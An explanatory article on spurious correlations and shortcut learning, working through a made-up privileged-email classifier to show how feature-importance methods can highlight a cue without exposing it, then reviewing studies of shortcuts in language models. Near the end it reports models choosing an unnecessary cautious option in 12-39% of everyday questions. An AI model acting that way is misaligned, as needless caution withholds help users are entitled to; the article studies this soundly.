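# Spurious correlations in trained models, and why feature-importance explanations can highlight them without revealing the error

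## What is a spurious correlation, and what does a feature-importance score measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or photographs into cows and camels. Developers usually train it on examples that already carry the right answer, called the label, by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model relies on correlations between the labels and properties of the inputs, called features. Some of these correlations are relevant to the task, while others are accidents of how the data was collected, or real regularities that nobody wanted the model to use. People commonly use feature-importance methods to find out which correlations a model relies on. These methods give each part of an input a score for its share in the prediction. The scores, also called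 attributions or salience, usually appear as coloured highlights on text and images.

### Terms

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in a given dataset but is not a valid reason for the label and may not hold elsewhere. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) give the example of the word "Spielberg" in film reviews. The word is correlated with positive reviews because critics liked many of Steven Spielberg's films, but the name itself expresses no praise, so a classifier that relies on it may misclassify negative reviews of a later film.

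A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation without every model trained on it learning the shortcut. For example, photographers tend to find cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier trained on their pictures can end up sorting by the colour of the ground and so label a cow on a beach as a camel. The ground colour is the cue, the property that the shortcut responds to. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a learned rule that one does not expect to keep working after a slight distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use.

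This is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary movements of the people around him. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not.

Leakage occurs when the input contains information that gives away the label but would not be available, or would not be legitimate to use, when the model makes a prediction. Suppose a railway trains a model to predict whether a train will be late, using a table of past journeys that includes a column "minutes late". The model will do perfectly in tests but will be useless for predicting delays, because that column can't be filled in until the train arrives.

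A confounder is a factor that influences both the input and the label and so creates a correlation between them. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against this and reserves the word for the common cause.

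The moon example comes from Bell and Wang (2024), *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and shows why the word "spurious" is confusing. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable. The link between tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, but brightness still predicts tides fairly well. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 relied on a causal definition. In the others, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

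All four grounds depend on what someone wants the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of bird photographs in which water in the background is correlated with waterbirds. The background is a spurious feature if the task is to recognise the kind of bird, but it would be the relevant one if the task were to classify habitats. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class, but *Navigating Shortcuts* rightly objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Using a spurious feature is not always harmful. The benchmark paper *Spawrious* (2023) notes that people use context too, and considers it a problem when the context alone is enough to trigger the label with no such object in the picture.

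### A constructed example

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones (roughly, confidential exchanges between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice). In this invented example, a classifier must sort 1,000 emails by whether they are privileged; 500 are and 500 are not. A confidentiality footer appears on 450 of the privileged emails and 50 of the others. A request for legal advice appears in 400 of the privileged emails and 100 of the others.

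The request is relevant to whether an email is privileged, but it isn't proof. An email containing a request may not be privileged if the client copied in an outsider, and a lawyer's reply may be privileged without containing a request. The footer is irrelevant to privilege, because the company's mail program adds it automatically to everything certain departments send, including lunch invitations. The footer is still the better predictor, since sorting by it alone gets 900 emails right, compared with 800 for the request alone.

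To calculate scores one also has to know how often the two features occur together. Suppose that within each class they occur independently of each other. That fixes the counts:

| Email contains | Privileged | Not privileged | Share privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer and request | 360 | 10 | 97.3% |
| Footer only | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| Request only | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| Neither | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

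A logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, reproduces the last column exactly. It adds up a score $z$ and converts it into a probability $p$:

$$z = -3.58 + 4.39\,x_{\text{footer}} + 2.77\,x_{\text{request}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. If the classifier labels an email privileged whenever $p$ exceeds 50%, the label depends only on whether the footer is present in all 1,000 cases. The request changes $p$, but never enough to move it across 50%. The model has learned a shortcut because training gave more weight to the footer, which reduces the error more than the request does.

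### What the methods compute

For one email that contains both the footer and the request, the model outputs 97.3%. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general task as dividing the credit for a prediction among the input features, relative to a reference point. The methods differ mostly in the reference point they use.

For a linear model one can read the credit off the weights. The score is a sum,

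$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i ,$$

and feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Here the footer contributes 4.39 and the request 2.77. These are logarithms of odds: the footer multiplies the odds of "privileged" by 81, the request by 16. Wang and Culotta inspected a classifier of film reviews in the same way and found that the name "seagal", after an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight in size than the word "failure", though both pointed towards a negative review. Larger models have no such list of weights, and the remaining methods are attempts to obtain something comparable from them.

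Occlusion removes a part of the input and runs the model again:

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the full input and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is the output without part $i$. Removing the footer lowers the probability from 97.3% to 30.8%, a drop of 66.5 percentage points. Removing the request instead lowers it to 69.2%, a drop of 28.1 points. In a real text, the person running the test has to choose how to remove a part, since they can delete the words or replace them with a neutral placeholder.

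The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures how fast the output would change if one turned the feature up or down by a tiny amount. In a linear model the gradient is the weight itself, which is why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it the natural counterpart of the weights in a deep network. Text needs one more step, because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers (an embedding) and the gradient of a word is a list of the same length. Bastings and colleagues describe two ways of turning it into a single score. One takes the overall size of the list, which gives a score without a plus or minus sign. The other, called gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the word's own embedding and adds up the products:

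$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

In the email both features have the value 1, so multiplying by the input changes nothing, and the scores are 0.116 for the footer and 0.073 for the request. They are small because the probability is already close to 1, where the curve is nearly flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the function to 1.

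Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer averages the gradients at tens or hundreds of small steps along a straight line. For images, the baseline may be a black picture. For the email, we use a message with neither footer nor request, which gives an output of 2.7%. The footer then receives 58.0 percentage points and the request 36.6. These scores add up to the full difference between 2.7% and 97.3%, a property called completeness.

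LIME replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simple one that a person can read. A program makes many copies of the input with random parts masked out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which parts were present. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the fit as

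$$\xi = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $L$ is the mismatch between the model $f$ and its simple stand-in $g$, $\pi_x$ the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. An email with two features has only four versions, and without the penalty a linear model fits their probabilities exactly, with 66.5 points for the footer and 28.1 for the request. The match with occlusion is a peculiarity of these numbers, since the footer happens to add the same amount with or without the request. Real texts have far too many versions to try them all, and Bastings and colleagues drew between 100 and 3,000 per text.

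Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. In Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given the features revealed so far. For the email, this is 50% before any feature is revealed. Revealing the footer raises it to 90%, and then revealing the request raises it to 97.3%. In the opposite order, the request raises it to 80% and the footer then raises it to 97.3%. The footer therefore adds 40 or 17.3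 points depending on the order, an average of 28.6, and the request adds 7.3 or 30 points, an average of 18.6.

Many SHAP programs calculate $v(S)$ differently, filling in the unknown features from other emails in the dataset regardless of what is already known about this one. The footer then gets 33.3 points and the request 14.0. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and in these emails they are not, because a message with a request is more likely to also have a footer.

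| Method | Reference | Footer | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Same email without the part | 66.5 | 28.1 |
| Gradient times input | A tiny change to the email | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Email with neither feature | 58.0 | 36.6 |
| LIME | Masked copies of the email | 66.5 | 28.1 |
| SHAP, expected prediction given known features | Average email | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| SHAP, unknown features filled in at random | Average email | 33.3 | 14.0 |

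All scores in the table are in percentage points. The amounts differ although all are correct, and the footer has the higher score in every calculation.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

These scores are local, meaning each one describes a single prediction. To describe the whole model, people often average them, and the result depends on whether they keep the signs. Under the fill-in version of SHAP, the footer scores +33.3 in the 500 emails that contain it and −33.3 in the 500 that don't, because its absence lowers the output. The average of these scores is zero, while the average of their absolute values is 33.3. Bar charts of "most important features" commonly show the average absolute value.

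SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the dataset-level relative of SHAP, divides the model's predictive performance among its features, measured by how much the model's error falls as features become known. With accuracy as a simple stand-in for error, the model goes from 50% by guessing to 90% with both features, and the Shapley formula assigns 25 of those 40 percentage points to the footer and 15 to the request. A SAGE score therefore depends on the model being right, unlike a local score, which can be large even on an email the model gets wrong.

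### Use, information and validity

Someone who sees a highlighted footer can take the highlight to mean that the model used the footer, that the footer carries information about the label, or that the footer is a valid reason for the label.

Feature-importance methods are designed to measure how a model uses its features, but they make different comparisons. A linear weight measures what a feature adds to the sum, and occlusion measures how the output changes when the feature is removed. The gradient covers only very small changes, and LIME covers only inputs close to the one being explained. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the whole difference between a reference output and the prediction among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues require any such method to give a score of zero to a feature on which the function does not depend. SHAP in its expected-prediction form does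 not always meet this requirement, because its scores also reflect what one feature reveals about another. For example, a second model could output 100% for every email with a footer and 0% for every other email, ignoring requests. Because a request makes a footer more likely, the expected prediction rises from 50% to 74% when the request becomes known, and the request receives 12 points even though the model did not use it.

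Whether a feature carries information about the label depends on the data, so one can check it by counting, without a model. Here, 450 of the 500 emails with a footer are privileged. None of the local scores uses the label of the email it explains, so one could compute all of them for an email whose true status nobody knows. SAGE does use the labels, but it measures how much the feature helps this particular model.

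None of the methods in the table measures validity, and none of their formulas includes a term for it. Wang and Culotta needed to separate genuine from spurious words, so they had two annotators judge whether, all else being equal, one would expect each word to be a determining factor in the label. The annotators agreed on 96% of the terms. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the scores don't measure causal effects in the world either. Deleting the footer, for example, lowers the model's output by 66.5 points but doesn't change the email's legal status.

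A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model used, even if the model was wrong to use it. A plausible explanation looks reasonable to a human reader but may not be faithful. If a display highlighted only the request for legal advice, it would look reasonable to a lawyer but would be unfaithful, because the model relies mostly on the footer. A display that gives the footer most of the colour is faithful, though it may strike the lawyer as odd. It may still seem sensible to a reader who thinks "confidential" is a legal status.

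An odd highlight is also ambiguous. A highlighted footer may mean that the model relies on the footer or that the attribution method assigned importance to the wrong feature. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. In the constructed example, anyone can check the highlight against the model's formula, but nobody has a readable formula for a network with millions of parameters.

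## Why do models learn shortcuts when the right features are available?

The email classifier could have used a relevant feature, the request for legal advice, but it classified every email by the footer. The footer was the better predictor in the training data, and training selects only for prediction, so this result is not a fault in the training procedure.

### What training minimises

Training searches for the values of the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write this as

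$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for bad outputs. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. No term in the formula distinguishes legitimate reasons for a label from accidental features.

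For the emails, one can find the minimum by hand. The counts for the footer are 450 to 50, so its presence multiplies the odds of "privileged" by 9 and its absence divides them by 9. For the request they are 400 to 100, which gives a factor of 4. Half of all the emails are privileged, so the odds start at 1, and because the two cues are independent within each class, the factors simply multiply. In logarithms, they add up:

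$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \pm\ln 9 \pm \ln 4 = \pm 2.20 \pm 1.39$$

Each sign is plus if the cue is present and minus if it is absent. The regression weights of 4.39 and 2.77 describe the same effects on a different scale. Each weight is the full change when a cue goes from absent to present, which moves the footer's share from −2.20 to +2.20.

The sum can only be 3.58, 0.81, −0.81 or −3.58, and it always has the same sign as the footer's score. The request adds or subtracts 1.39 in every email, 39% of the combined size of the two scores, but it never changes the decision.

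A model that ignored the footer would be more sensible, but its average loss would be 0.500, compared with 0.252 for the model that uses both cues. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and using the footer alone gives 0.325. Because training reduces average loss, it favors the model that uses both cues over the more sensible one.

Suppose a new client's mail program adds the footer to every email. The sum is never below 0.81, so the model labels everything privileged. Accuracy falls from 90% to 50% if half of the client's emails are privileged, and to 10% if only one in ten is. Sorting by the request alone would still get 80% right in both cases if requests are as informative as before. The model still outputs 97.3% for emails with a request and 69.2% for those without, so someone who noticed the problem could raise accuracy to 80% by moving the cut-off from 50% to 80%. At a client with no footers,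 the model labels nothing privileged, and confidential emails go to the opposing side.

### Where the cues come from

Many cues come from how people collected the data. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives the example of a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays. A model can learn to associate the marking with a disease and then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. The mix of patients in the data can also create a shortcut. If most of the pneumonia patients in a dataset are older, a model may predict pneumonia only for older patients.

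Templates are another source. Forms and standard letters put identical text on thousands of documents, as the mail program does with the footer. Developers of language models also use templates to turn existing datasets into instructions, inserting each example into one of a few fixed sentences.

Annotators' habits can also create spurious correlations. MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, is a standard dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction", meaning the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word is present.

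Some cues leak the outcome because someone wrote the text after the outcome was known. A lawyer who has decided to withhold an email may rename the file to reflect that decision, and court judgments and hospital notes can contain similar traces.

A cue can also reflect a real pattern. Wang and Culotta point out that the names of certain ethnic groups correlate with toxic online comments because members of those groups are often the victims of harassment. A classifier that relies on the names will flag harmless comments about those groups.

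Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. With a million emails in the same proportions, the best model would still add 2.20 for the footer and 1.39 for the request. Ravuru and Srivastava cite earlier research in which biases from the annotation process became more pronounced as datasets grew.

### Why some cues win over others

Training usually starts with weights near zero and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. At the start, the email model gives every email a 50% chance of being privileged. If a feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the initial pull on its weight is the number of privileged emails that contain it minus the number of other emails that do, divided by twice the total number of emails. That gives (450 − 50)/2,000 = 0.20 for the footer and (400 − 100)/2,000 = 0.15 for the request. A "withheld" stamp that appeared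 on 20 privileged emails and no others would be a perfect sign of privilege, but its pull would be only 0.01. Because the pull depends on how common a cue is as well as how reliable it is, the model at first learns a common, fairly reliable cue faster than a rare, perfect one.

A model can learn to use the footer even when the request alone is always enough to give the right label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied easy tasks of this kind and found that simple classifiers still used the spurious feature. They traced this to two kinds of imbalance in the data, one of which is geometric. A model can sort most examples by the spurious feature and memorise the few exceptions, which may take smaller weights than ignoring that feature.

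The other is statistical and concerns the speed of training. Suppose every privileged email contains a request and no other email does, while the footer is still right 90% of the time. Let $a$ be the weight of the request and $b$ that of the footer, with each feature counted as +1 or −1. The average loss is then

$$0.9\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big) + 0.1\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(a-b)}\big)$$

The first term covers the emails where footer and request agree, and the second covers those where they disagree. After 1,000 training steps of size 0.1, the request's weight $a$ is about 4.0 and the footer's weight $b$ is about 1.1. After 100,000 steps, $a$ has reached 8.7 and $b$ is still 1.1. The footer loses influence only because $a$ keeps growing, and it does so ever more slowly. In this example the request still determines every prediction. But if an unusual phrasing made a request register at only a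 quarter of its normal strength, the footer would outweigh it in the model trained for 1,000 steps.

Simplicity also matters in a neural network, because the network has to construct its features from raw words or pixels. A footer that is the same string every time is easier to learn than a request for legal advice, which people can word in many ways. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate passages of Spanish code from passages of English prose. The model could sort these examples perfectly either by language or by whether they were code or prose. When the researcher tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

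The experiment went on to cover 37 properties of text in 663 pairs, with each pair trained in both possible combinations. The properties included tone, jargon, capital letters, falsehood and a planted nonsense string. For each pair, the researcher measured how far the model's log-odds leaned towards one property on passages where the two conflicted. A single number per property, its "strength", predicted most of the results, much as chess ratings predict games. Strengths calculated without a given pair correctly predicted which property the model would favour in that pair 92.4% of the time.

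The language of the passage and "leetspeak" (spelling with digits in place of letters), both visible in every line, were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. For instance, the researcher trained a model on passages that were either first-person and false or impersonal and true, then showed it impersonal passages in which every sentence was false. The model still grouped them by grammatical person, so its behaviour depended on the form of the text and hardly on its truth.

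The model could still use the weaker property, though. Naming the intended property in the instruction moved the fine-tuned model towards it in most cases. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, such as English code with the label for code, corrected the remaining combination in 69% of pairs, but regularly failed when one property was much stronger than the other. These results need some caution because AI agents did most of the work, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, while giving the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The two properties were also perfectly correlated in the main experiments, which is rare in real data.

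Different models can also learn different cues from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT, an older language model, used cues to predict "contradiction" in MNLI that RoBERTa, a similar model, did not use.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the cue is as reliable in the test data as in the training data. If the developer had set aside 200 of the emails, about 180 would have a footer that matched the label, and a model that relied on the footer would score about 90%.

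Wang and Culotta therefore split their test data into a majority group, where the spurious cue points to the right label, and a minority group, where it points to the wrong one. Of the 1,000 emails, the model gets all 900 in the majority group right and all 100 in the minority group wrong. The minority group consists of 50 privileged emails without a footer and 50 non-privileged emails with one. A model that used only the request would get 80% right in both groups. However, making this split requires already knowing the cue.

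Testing on data from other sources is more demanding, but the average score can still mislead. Suppose a developer tests at ten clients of equal size, nine of which use the footer as before while the tenth puts it on everything. The footer model gets 90% right at the nine clients and 50% at the tenth, so it averages 86%, compared with 80% for a model that uses only the request. Based on the average, the developer would choose the footer model, even though it is 30 points worse at the tenth client.

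Earlier work had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too, and many people took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) looked for exceptions in widely used test collections. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used a program to search for subsets of the new examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse.

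The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were then tested on a fifth. Over all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. The table gives the largest subset found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

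| Task | New examples | Largest subset with reversed relationship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

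A search for a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance, so the controls are important. One group of models was used to select the subsets, and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that most models got wrong had a correlation close to zero. The better models' failures on the selected images were therefore systematic, and not simply a result of difficulty. But the method doesn't identify the cue. For the X-rays, patient data offered a hint, since models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. For some of the photographs, other AI models were asked what the subsets had in common and gave no consistent answers.

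In Jarvis's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is stronger than the table supports, because a correlation of −0.3 means only that better models tend to do worse on the subset. On a related point, Salaudeen and colleagues are careful to write in the published abstract that the familiar positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging, where an earlier version had "is often".

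### Do large language models still do this?

Researchers have recently found shortcuts in large language models, both after fine-tuning and when people simply ask them questions. This happens even though these models learn from far more varied text than an email classifier does, which might make any single cue less useful.

The evidence from fine-tuning is easier to interpret, because researchers know what the models learned from. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements of fact from Wikipedia. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, such as "X has an association with Y", so the pattern gave no information about the answer. The researchers then asked the models for the same facts in the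 pattern of a different subject area.

The instruction-tuned versions completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% with the pattern from another area, where the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did worst. Replacing key words with their opposites reversed the sentence's meaning but barely changed accuracy (90% to 93%) as long as the pattern stayed the same. But random words in the same pattern reduced accuracy to 24% or less, so the models did not rely on the pattern alone.

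Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on existing tasks. When they asked for the sentiment of tweets using synonyms of the original instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with patterns from its "home" group and 36% with others. The figures were 100% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama-4-Maverick showed no difference. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o's training data included these instructions. The researchers also assigned a pattern to the home group if the model had answered correctly with it before, so some difference was expected anyway.

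Other experiments with planted correlations had similar results. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked certain family names to personal attributes in the training data. The stronger the link, the more often models gave confident false answers that followed it. Neither training the models to decline uncertain questions nor examining their internal states reliably exposed these answers. The effect isn't always large. In an instruction-following task from *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), three Llama models trained on people's preferences between answers averaged 40.1% accuracy when spurious examples made up 10% of the data and 37.1% when they made up 90%.

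Models that work with images have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested them on questions about images with misleading cues. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 51.45% correctly, about 11 points better than guessing. Across the models, accuracy was 31 to 50 points higher on images without such cues. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning on images with a wide range of spurious cues helped with cues that were new to the model, but the larger the share of these images in the training data, the lower the accuracy on ordinary images.

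For the newest models, the best evidence comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should one walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The car has to be there, but most chatbots recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*The Model Says Walk*, 2026) gave seven open models the question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is always correct, so distance should make no difference. But the models' preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. Six models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its preference followed a curve of the same shape. It was right because its overall preference for walking was weaker.

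Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in one fact, such as whether the thing to be moved is a couch or a lamp. In one version an unstated requirement rules out the convenient option, and in the other it doesn't apply. Five people rated each version. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time when the requirement applied, but it chose the cautious option unnecessarily in 18% of its answers. For all ten models this figure was between 12% and 39%, compared with 10% for the human raters. Always choosing the cautious option is itself a shortcut, and a model that used it would get full marks on a test containing only the questions where the requirement applies.

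The original weakness also remained. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was correct only 47% of the time. The researchers tried three kinds of extra instruction on four models, including "think step by step" and a request to list the necessary conditions first. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, of about four percentage points.

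These results describe behaviour, and nobody outside the companies can trace them to particular training data. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so the models are applying a useful rule where it doesn't hold, which differs slightly from relying on an email footer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a related pattern: when a question requires combining two or more facts, models often link it to the answer without working out the fact in between. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the questions that allowed this.

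## How can an importance display be accurate and still hide the error?

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a shortcut, so developers often use importance scores to see what a model relies on. To find the error this way, a reader has to notice the cue among the highlights and recognise that it is a bad reason for the prediction. Readers can fail at either step even when the scores correctly show what the model relies on. Experiments with planted shortcuts have found that the scores are not always correct.

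### A cue can look like a good reason

Suppose the footer in the email example reads "This message is privileged and confidential. Please delete if misdirected." A display for the label "privileged" highlights the footer, including the words "privileged" and "confidential". Those words would be reasonable evidence if a lawyer had typed them after thinking about the message, but the mail program adds them automatically, even to lunch invitations.

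The scores can be the same in these two situations. At a second company, lawyers might add the same footer by hand whenever they believe a message is privileged. If its 1,000 emails have the same counts as before, training produces the same model, and every method gives the same scores. But the footer is a reasonable basis for the label only at the second company. The difference is how the footer got into the emails, which can't be determined from the model and the email alone. A reader who doesn't know how the mail program works can't determine it from the scores either.

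A hospital's marking in the corner of an X-ray is easier to recognize as a spurious cue because it obviously isn't a symptom. Spurious cues are more likely to look relevant in text than in images, because standard phrases usually share the vocabulary of the field.

### The credit is divided among many words

So far the footer has counted as a single feature, but most text displays score each word separately. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value has a simple form, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives as

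$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average value. Since each feature appears in half of the emails, this gives the familiar log-odds of 2.20 for the footer and 1.39 for the request.

Now suppose the ten footer words are separate features and, for simplicity, appear nowhere else. Any ten weights that add up to 4.39 produce the same predictions. If training starts with every weight at zero, the ten weights receive equal updates and each ends up at 0.44. Each footer word then scores 0.22. If a single word such as "advice" signals the request, it scores 1.39, about six times as much as any footer word. The reader sees a sensible word in bright colour and ten pale ones in the footer, although the footer still determines every label.

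Adding the ten scores gives 2.20 again, so the information isn't lost. But the reader has to know which words belong together, which is easy for a footer and hard for template phrases scattered through a document. The score for a real request would also be spread across several words, but the score for a longer passage is spread across more.

A neural network might instead learn that any one of the ten words is enough. Occlusion that removes one word at a time then misses the footer's effect entirely, because nine footer words remain after each deletion and the output stays the same. All ten words score zero, so adding up their scores doesn't help. Only deleting the whole footer at once reveals the effect.

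Shapley values do somewhat better. The reference is an email with neither footer nor request. The first footer word revealed produces the footer's whole effect of 4.39. Each footer word comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each receives 0.44, while "advice" receives 2.77. The even split is deliberate. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) quotes the axiom behind it, which assigns equal contributions to two feature values that have an identical influence on the prediction.

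### The cue has no place on the page

Some cues are properties of the whole input. Suppose a model labels every email of more than 300 words as privileged. In a 400-word email, deleting any single word leaves 399, so occlusion gives every word an importance of zero. Shapley values give each word 1/400 of the effect. Both results are correct, but readers who aren't already thinking of length won't infer it from faint, uniform highlighting.

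A display can also hide an error that depends on word order. If a model labels an email privileged only when "client" comes before "counsel", the display can highlight both words, which look like sensible reasons, without showing that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues tested only cues made of particular words, partly because highlights suit those best. They doubted that a person could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights, and cited earlier work suggesting that importance scores may not be enough for cues beyond the level of words.

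A hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that produces slightly blurred pictures. A model could then learn to associate blur with disease. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels across the image, so no single spot contains it. The highlights might fall on the edges of the lungs, where blur changes the pixels most and where a doctor might also look for disease.

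People cannot see some of the cues that models use. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that neural networks can predict a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, while clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in a training set were women, a model could use signs of sex as a shortcut, and the highlights would fall on ordinary-looking brain tissue.

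Achara and colleagues therefore compare models instead of relying on a person to inspect the pictures. They rank image regions by importance across a whole dataset, then check whether the ranking resembles those of two other models, one trained to predict the patient's sex and one trained on balanced data. In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, their measures varied with the strength of the spurious correlation and distinguished localized cues from diffuse ones. However, users of the method must already suspect a particular attribute and have it recorded for each image.

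### The cue is missing

The email classifier also treats the absence of a footer as evidence against privilege. It gives an email that requests advice but has no footer a 31% probability of being privileged, and labels it "not privileged". A text display can only colour words that are there, so the one strong highlight is on the request, which counts towards "privileged", and nothing on the page explains the "not privileged" label.

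A table of features would be better, because SHAP would list the missing footer at −2.20. Gradient times input would still give the footer a score of zero, because the feature's value is zero.

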